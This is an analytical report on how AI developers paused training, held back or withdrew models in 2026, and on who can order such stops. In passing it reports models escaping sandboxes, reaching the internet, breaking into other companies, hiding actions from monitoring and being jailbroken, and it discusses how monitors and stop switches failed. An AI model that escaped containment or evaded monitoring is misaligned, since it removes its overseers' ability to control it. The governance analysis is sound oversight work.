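Investors heard about the delay before the public did. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files before first selling shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, it listed among its risks a recent decision to delay the start of pretraining for a new model by more than a month.

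The filing also makes one rumour about the delay less plausible. Over the last weekend of November, people in the industry speculated that Anthropic had made an alarming breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed this and that some experts thought the claims were overblown. The company had decided on the delay at least a month before the rumour, though any such breakthrough could also have come earlier. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

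### Fourteen days before a new model joins the research

Amodei's essay also announced the 14-day wait, which applies to each new model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. According to UA.News, Amodei compared the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor and suggested that it might grow longer over time.

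METR's findings help explain why Anthropic would restrict this activity in particular. METR's evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. In November they reported that progress on well-specified tasks by Anthropic's models had roughly doubled in speed, though the true multiple could be between 1.3 and 3. Around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' summary.

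During the wait, Anthropic gives up only its newest model, and its researchers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would make research 10% faster than its predecessor does, the company would lose 1.4 days of progress at the old pace by going 14 days without it. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 14 days of progress. The wait therefore slows research only a little while each model improves slightly on the last, but much more when improvement is rapid, which is also when a wait would be most useful and a company would be most tempted to shorten it.

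The actual loss may be smaller still, because Anthropic would presumably test a new model before giving it to all its researchers and could do some of that testing during the 14 days.

Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as capabilities work. For example, a security team might ask the new model to make the company's training software more robust against intruders, and the repairs might also stop large runs from crashing, which would speed up the next model. Tech Trenches objects that the company makes these decisions itself. The blog, written by someone who works with AI coding agents every day, compares the wait to a file of written rules for such agents, and describes one agent that twice ignored a rule in capital letters.

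According to the blog, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work falls on which side of the line, but does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model. Such a log need not be hard to keep, since OpenAI's Control Room already gives every research task an identifier and has to approve each answer from a model.

### The cases side by side

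The table lists the halts at the two companies. The last column shows who reported each halt and, where the report relays a company's own account, which company.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What kept running | Length | What ended it | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model, disclosed in July | The model got round safeguards | Staff access to that model | Presumably, use of other models | Unclear; limited access returned weeks before the disclosure | New tests and monitoring | OpenAI, via IT Brief New Zealand |
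| OpenAI: research with tools, from 20 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet from research clusters | Customer products | Varied by workload | Review of each workload | OpenAI; Help Net Security |
| OpenAI: RL training, probably between 20 July and 18 August | Break-in; possible critical cyber capability in Astra | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
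| OpenAI: largest planned RL run, until 28 August | As above | That run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Probably under six weeks | OpenAI's own judgement | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Astra and cyber work, from 7 August | Possible critical cyber capability | Workloads outside the secured environments | Workloads that met the new rules | Varied by workload | Move to secured environments | OpenAI, via Axios |
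| OpenAI: most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Customer products; agents searching for flaws | 11 days | Repairs and a ban on internet access in training | OpenAI, via Asianet Newsable and Exame |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments, summer | Followed intrusions by its own models | Those environments; external cyber evaluations | Presumably, lower-risk environments | Several weeks | Unclear | Anthropic |
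| Anthropic: pretraining, November to January | Precaution | Start of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research; products | At least six weeks | Still to come; Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic, via Nolan and UA.News |
| Anthropic: new frontier models, announced 30 November | Precaution | Use of each new model in capabilities research | Alignment, security and safety work | 14 days per model | The calendar | Anthropic, via UA.News |

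### Short stops with a list of repairs

OpenAI and Anthropic can stop training for days or weeks. OpenAI did so twice in three months, and in September it stopped most of what its best models were doing. These halts are evidence of that ability, whereas a year earlier the only evidence was policy text.

OpenAI knew from the start what it had to do to end its halts. It had to isolate environments and patch software, and it could tell when most of that work was done. Neither company has yet had to wait for a solution that nobody knew how to find, which is the situation METR had in mind when it wrote about an indefinite pause.

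OpenAI came closest to that situation in the autumn. It cited the current state of alignment research as one reason for keeping models off the internet during training. It then found a way to train that depended less on the models behaving well, rather than staying stopped until the research improved. This was a sensible decision, and a company under commercial pressure will nearly always look for one like it. The September halt is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it could find no safe way to continue.

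Neither company has had to stay stopped for months while its customers left for a rival's better model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's halt, and OpenAI did not resume for another nine days. But OpenAI had only just begun to offer Astra, and few business customers could have switched suppliers in that time. Anthropic had already decided to postpone its pretraining when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell. Any commercial harm from the delay would come much later, when its next model was late.

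Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to regard unilateral halts as a stopgap. He told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries". None of the halts in the table was coordinated in this way, so they don't show whether a coordinated pause would hold.

The table also covers only two of the five leading American developers. ABC News reported that Meta, like Anthropic, had disclosed hacks that its models carried out on their own initiative. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI have policies that provide for stopping some activities, but any of them could have halted a run in 2026 without outsiders learning of it. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cannot show whether the other three companies are more or less able to pause.

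### What anyone outside could confirm

Tech Trenches called Anthropic's delay "a pause you cannot see" because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic's documents are the only source for both dates, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is ready. The blog also matches the dates of the company's warnings about AI to those of its product launches and financing, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the timing was deliberate.

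The criticism is right about the exact dates but too strong about the delay itself. A false statement in a registration document can bring legal penalties, so the author accepts that Anthropic did move something. The penalties also make the S-1 better evidence than an essay would be. It supports a delay of more than a month to a new frontier model, roughly what Amodei later described, but it doesn't show whether the November date was realistic. A company might set an optimistic date, need more time for ordinary engineering reasons, and do useful security work in the meantime. An outsider who saw only the filing could not distinguish this from a deliberate pause.

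METR's evaluators were in a better position to see, but they left Anthropic on 29 October, before the run was due to start. They could at most have seen that the run was scheduled and that Anthropic had decided to move it. The press reported their finding about the speed of progress. Tech Trenches and Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* both describe it, but neither mentions any confirmation of the dates. The evaluators' stay began in mid-August, so it may also have overlapped with the pause in higher-risk RL environments.

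The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. These were not necessarily the repairs OpenAI made during its September halt. OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to resume training after that halt.

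A White House official also commented on the August slowdown, telling the press that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI was serious enough about the plan to put it on record with people it would not want to mislead. But the official was repeating OpenAI's account and had no stated means of checking whether any training run had stopped.

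Confirming a halt should be easier than judging whether a model is safe. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks, and a company's scheduling records should show when the run started and whether anything ran in its place. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could read those records and publish the dates without revealing anything about the model. The evaluator would still need the company's permission to publish, so access to the records does not guarantee that the public will learn what is in them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

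## Releases held back and models withdrawn

Few models have been withdrawn, but withdrawals are much easier to confirm than training halts because customers notice them at once. The public learns of a finished, unreleased model only if the developer mentions it, so there have probably been more release holds than anyone outside the companies knows about.

### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic first held back a model in the summer of 2022, when it was a start-up of about 50 people. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, it had finished training the first Claude but kept it for internal safety testing because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". This was a harder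 test than any hold of 2026 because Anthropic had no other product to sell, though it also had no customers to lose.

The hold on Claude Mythos Preview is better documented. Amodei says Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026. In April it announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model could, with little human guidance, find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

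On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small number of Glasswing partners, so it was still held back from general release.

In October Amodei wrote, in a post quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the delay. He gave no figure, and he had reason to stress the sacrifice because he was defending the company against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, judged Fable 5 the best model available to the public when it came out. If he was right, the four-month delay had not used up Anthropic's whole lead.

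R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced Anthropic's decision to wait. Two weeks before the Mythos announcement, OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora, which reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run and had earned $2.1 million in total. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent software. Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was a cover for the shortage or just marketing.

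But a company that was only waiting for chips would not have needed to do as much safety work as Anthropic did. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. The shortage may still have made the decision easier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the choices Amodei listed, including the Mythos delay, were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. To the extent that this was true of Mythos, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a model it had enough chips to serve.

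The hold also didn't contain the model completely. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The model had also escaped from its sandbox during testing, which a researcher discovered when it emailed him. A release hold doesn't keep a capability scarce for long either. In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, the company said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

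### What stayed on sale

Anthropic released two less capable models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while it withheld Mythos. OpenAI and Meta also had other models on the market when they held back releases later in the year.

In September OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on cyber requests and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group. Holding back only part of a model loses the least revenue, because most customers never ask for the missing function. But it depends on restrictions that a cleverly worded request might get around, which isn't a risk with an unreleased model.

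OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale but held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, entirely. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers voiced safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned the public release for October.

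OpenAI held this model back because it was worried about what the model would do without permission, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos because it feared what customers would do with it. A release hold does little to reduce the danger of a model acting without permission inside the company.

Much less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta attributed the break-in to a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular, and it is unclear whether the incident prompted the delay. Zuckerberg seems to have cited the delay as evidence that companies can make such decisions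 on their own, but outsiders would need to know its length and cause to judge that.

Press accounts of Anthropic's November hold differ on how much it covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* wrote that the company had delayed releasing "some" of its frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard. Tech Trenches also reads the hold as partial, and it probably is, since Scripps News notes that Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Amodei called the delays costly, and they affected both internal and commercial launches.

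Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the company's shares began trading in November. Tech Trenches concludes that the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on schedule. The blog is right that the hold has done little commercial harm so far, but that doesn't make the hold insincere, because a company can reasonably sell a model whose safeguards are ready while withholding one whose safeguards aren't.

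### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment too.

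The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company that can suspend a model only for all users at once will sometimes have to cut off more people than necessary. That makes a suspension more disruptive, and might make a company hesitate when it is deciding for itself whether to stop.

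Access ended the same day, though Anthropic's other models kept running. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a secondary account, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a last successful request to the model before the next one returned a 404 ("not found") error. Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and said it did not know "if or when access to the model will be restored".

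The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It later established that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law.

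Anthropic found in its tests that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though other researchers could presumably repeat the tests on the publicly available models.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explained why officials might have worried anyway. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, without Fable's safeguards, was too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose much the same danger. Anthropic's tests are evidence against the claim that this jailbreak exposed something dangerous, but they cannot rule out that someone will find a worse one. The company expects researchers to eventually find a jailbreak that defeats most of a model's safeguards.

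Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

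On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic made the repair, but the government decided when it was sufficient. No company policy provides for a government making that decision. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

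The government has also tried to influence releases in advance. A week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. A company that complied would in effect hold every model for a month, though it could use the time for final tests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

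The Fable 5 suspension is good evidence that a developer can switch off a widely used model within hours, but not that Anthropic would choose to, since the company disagreed with the order and spent the suspension trying to get the model back. Afterwards, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. It promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe ones, but didn't say which jailbreak, if any, would lead it to take a model offline itself.

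### Falling back on an older model

Since 2024, Anthropic had assumed in its policy that a withdrawn model would have a less capable replacement. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, the replacement was Opus 4.8. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 as a separate option, and thezvi noted at the time that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, so customers could go back to the model they had been using earlier that week.

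Suppose a law firm gets $100 of value from reviewing a contract with a developer's newest model and $90 with the one before it. If the developer withdraws only the newest model, the firm loses $10 per contract. If it withdraws both, the firm loses $100 per contract, minus whatever value it can get from a rival's model or a human reviewer.

The loss is larger for tasks that only the new model can do. thezvi found Fable 5 useful for work he had not bothered to consult earlier models on. The Glasswing partners were in a similar position, because Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The loss also grows the longer a model is available. Few businesses could have rebuilt their products around Fable 5 in three days, but after a year many would have software that failed with anything weaker.

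Anthropic already sent questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked to Opus 4.8, and thezvi estimated that this happened with about 5% of ordinary queries. During the suspension, however, developers got an error message, according to devtake. An error may be the better choice, because a program that receives a weaker model's answers without warning can go wrong in ways that nobody notices. But customers then have to do some of the work of switching to the older model, which may take days for a business that has never tested its software with it.

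In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. Some expert testers had felt before the release that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its test results and user trials looked good. Three days after the launch, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few customers had reason to complain about the rollback, since they got back a model they had been using the week before.

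When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, which was possible because it was still serving the model to developers. The reversal shows how quickly users can change a company's mind, even when the replacement is better by most measures. It doesn't show that OpenAI would bring back a dangerous model, because OpenAI hadn't removed GPT-4o for safety reasons.

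An older model is a good fallback only if it lacks the danger that led to the withdrawal. If Anthropic's tests were right, customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June could still get the output that had alarmed the government, so the suspension removed very little of that danger. If the output had been dangerous, the government would logically have had to order Opus 4.8 and several of Anthropic's rivals' models withdrawn too.

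This problem will grow as the older models that a company could fall back on become dangerous too. If OpenAI had to withdraw a successor to GPT-6 Astra, the obvious replacement would be Astra, which the company has designated Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI could go back to a model from before that designation, but customers would lose more, and the company would need to have kept that model running. Keeping an older model ready for heavy use takes chips that the company could use for newer ones, so it has an incentive to retire older models, which makes each later withdrawal harder.

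### Every model at once

No developer appears to have ever deliberately stopped serving all its frontier models to all its customers. The closest case may be in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data. The withdrawal lasted longer than the Fable 5 suspension and left Italian users without even an older version, but it affected only one country.

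Accidental outages are closer to a pause in one respect, since they interrupt the service itself. R&D World reported that Anthropic's claude.ai was up 98.73% of the time over the 90 days to early April 2026, which means about 27 hours of disruption. Customers evidently tolerate short interruptions, but they expect the company to be working urgently to restore the service. They might react differently to a company that could restore it but refused to.

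A complete stop would also depend on other companies. Anthropic sells its models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the Fable 5 controls ended, it restored its own services on 1 July and promised to restore access on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. In June a government order gave these partners little reason to object. If Anthropic decided on its own to stop everything, some of them might ask for an explanation or cite their contracts, and their customers might start looking for another supplier.

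Withdrawing all of a developer's models could itself be dangerous. Anthropic argued in June that people who defend computer systems use the disputed capability every day. If a developer turned off all its models, those people would suddenly lose their tools, while attackers could keep using rivals' models or ones they had already downloaded. The developer could reduce the harm by giving defenders notice or letting them keep access for longer, as the government did when it allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned. But this would work only if the danger came from customers misusing the models, because if the models themselves were the danger, even trusted users would have to stop using them.

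## Who can order a stop, and whether it has been rehearsed

As far as outsiders can tell, every stop at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 either had the chief executive's support or came from the government. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a safety officer, a board committee or a trustee wants to stop and the chief executive wants to carry on. The closest case was GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about it, but the company's leaders agreed to hold it back.

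The scaling policies contain little about who can order a stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that companies have published. It lists accountability and conditions for halting development among their shared features, but not naming the person who gives the order. Identifying that person requires looking at each company's governance rules and at who holds its voting power.

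### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. The company's leadership, meaning chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The Preparedness Framework states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". If its members wanted to hold a release and Altman did not, the release would go ahead unless the board stepped in.

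The group does have the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This matters because leadership would never have to formally decide on the safeguards of a model that fell outside the framework.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the next step up. In September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee would have the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The 2025 framework, which is vaguer, lets the committee review decisions and demand reports but gives the board the power to reverse a decision or impose a different one.

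The terms on which Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 give the committee's power a firmer basis. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's directors. Under those terms, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

The committee can halt a release, but its power over training is less clear. Its oversight extends to model development, and OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the committee oversees the company's decisions as a model moves from research to internal use to release. The board's general power to reverse decisions would presumably cover a decision to keep training. But directors depend on managers to tell them about such a decision, and they can hardly meet in time to deal with a training run that goes wrong overnight.

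A board's legal power may also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. That dispute was not about a pause, and the board explained itself badly. Directors who halted a release because of a danger they could describe might keep the staff's support, but they would still depend on employees who could quit.

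OpenAI also reorganised the people who would bring a danger to the committee's attention. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish report from July, the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and Saachi Jain replaced him for the time being. The safety department now reports to Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. He may well be right, but one executive is now responsible for both the research and the people whose job is sometimes to interrupt it.

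Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in the same month OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's trustees and its new shareholders

Until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy, the chief executive shared the decision with a responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Relevant training and deployment decisions needed the officer's approval, and the officer had to notify the board of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. This gave the officer more power than OpenAI's group, which gives advice. But the officer is part of the management that the chief executive leads, and since October 2024 the role has belonged to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A founder is harder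 to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has more to lose from a long pause.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, is further from management. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and, as the Trust's powers phased in, could elect a majority of the directors. They can also refuse to approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Refusing approval is not the same as ordering a halt, though it would be awkward for Anthropic to continue regardless.

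The trustees' main power is to choose directors, who can replace the chief executive. That might be enough to keep a pause going for months against a management that wanted to end it, but it would be too slow to stop a training run within hours.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion. When Anthropic first described the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the listed company's charter keeps that provision, the trustees' independence depends on how the votes are divided among founders, early investors and new public shareholders. A supermajority would ordinarily be hard to assemble, but a long and expensive pause might unite enough shareholders to form one.

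Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Directors who voted for a pause would therefore have a good defense if shareholders sued over lost profits, but the law would not require them to pause. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty, so someone endangered by a model could not sue on that basis to force a pause.

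### Founders who cannot be outvoted

At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the safety case for a dangerous model, but DeepMind is a unit of Google and has no board that could reject Google's decisions. In 2021 Google ended years of talks in which DeepMind's leaders had sought a more independent legal structure. Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind and answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares, although neither manages the company.

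Meta's framework leaves the release decision to a leadership team. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and he holds about three-fifths of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which became part of his company SpaceX in February 2026. In its 2025 policy, xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each main danger, but that person would work for Musk.

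Zuckerberg's control would let him halt Meta's training for a year, and shareholders could not remove him. An executive without special shares might be forced out by the second quarter. But if Zuckerberg or Musk did not want to stop, nobody inside their companies could make them. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and announced xAI about four months later, so he evidently did not think the letter's argument obliged him to refrain from competing.

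### Who outside could compel a stop

The European Commission is the clearest case of an outsider with a legal power to intervene. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it can demand access to evaluate the model and open a dialogue with the company, and it can accept binding commitments in place of an order. These orders apply to what a company sells in Europe, so they could take a model away from several hundred million people, but a training run in an American data centre would be much harder to reach. OpenAI, for example, names an Irish subsidiary in its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the provider of its models in the EU, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. A different OpenAI company is responsible for the same models in the United States.

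No American official has a general power to stop a training run. The June order against Fable 5 applied only to access. Amodei wants to change this. In September, according to NDTV Profit, he favoured checkpoints requiring evidence of specific safety properties before a model that reached a defined capability could advance or be deployed. The legislative principles in his November essay go further by having a government agency set and enforce the thresholds. Tech Trenches observed that he named no bill, sponsor or committee for his proposed limit on speed.

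Anthropic had already been pitching a different draft bill to Congress. Politico reported on it in October, and the full 37-page text leaked three days later. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

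| Power | Status | Who decides | What they must find | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Sale and use in the EU |
| Export controls | Used against Fable 5 in June 2026 | Department of Commerce | A national security concern; the June letter gave no details | Access by foreign nationals |
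| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | A federal judge, at the request of Commerce | Imminent risk of the harms above | A model |
| Amodei's November principles | No bill text | A government agency | A capability threshold crossed without matching safeguards | Training, internal use and release |

The last two rows differ most in who has to prove what. Amodei's principles require a company at a threshold to show that its safeguards are good enough, while the draft bill requires the government to show that disaster is close, which is very hard when a model has not yet done anything. Amodei says the Hugging Face break-in caused little tangible damage, so a judge applying the draft probably could not have halted anything because of it unless the government had proved that something far worse was about to follow.

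Tech Trenches treats the leaked draft as a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. That may be unfair, because a company lobbying Congress drafts what it thinks can pass, and Anthropic's position could have changed in six weeks. Anthropic had also just spent 18 days under an order issued without a hearing or detailed reasons, so its preference for a judge is understandable. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and an Anthropic policy staffer then said the company would update that language.

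Embedded evaluators would have no power to order a stop. Under Amodei's plan, they could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. A company that ignored them would have to do so in public, which has some value, but the chief executive would still decide whether to stop.

### Two and a half hours in September

The best public evidence on whether a stop order works is a small failure at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, the company's monitoring flagged a training run, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes. The run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI did not introduce Control Room, which has a 35-second stop, until November, and CIOL noted that the company had disclosed no independent results for it.

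NDTV quoted OpenAI as explaining that the delay occurred because the failure of the automatic stop had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect a dangerous run to be stopped automatically may assume that a run still going is harmless. An automatic stop that sometimes fails can therefore be worse than none, unless staff know that they have to act when it does nothing.

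In August, OpenAI had announced a 30-minute limit for top-priority alerts. If the September alert had that priority, the staff exceeded the limit by about two hours, but the alert may have ranked lower. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found that its monitoring had not given every similar incident the severity the company expected. OpenAI also found that an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had sometimes been mistaken for a sign that it had never escaped.

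The two and a half hours that night, about 9,000 seconds, went on deciding whether to stop, so a faster switch would have saved almost nothing. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report, a job now stops automatically, without anyone having to decide, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

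That is a sensible fix for the failure that happened. But if a model did something that wasn't on the list, the person on call would still have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to interrupt an expensive run. Whether they would stop it depends a good deal on whether they had done so before.

### Drills that companies promised

When OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it promised regular safety drills to test itself against the pressures of its business and its own culture. The April 2025 version lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI explained that it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously attacking its own safeguards to see whether they held. Seventeen months later, its staff could not agree on whether to stop a run.

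The company reasonably argued that an annual drill reveals little about software that changes every week, and that continuous attacks can keep up with it. But those attacks test the safeguards, and the September failure was a human one. A drill tests whether the right person picks up the phone, knows that the decision is theirs, and is willing to make it.

OpenAI has rehearsed part of the process. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the July break-in with its new monitoring switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the replay could not show how the agents would have reacted to the monitoring, and it did not require anyone to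 order a stop.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes an incident response plan with procedures for judging severity, teams that contain the problem, and reviews afterwards. The framework defines loss of control partly as the inability to shut down a model, but it does not mention practising a shutdown.

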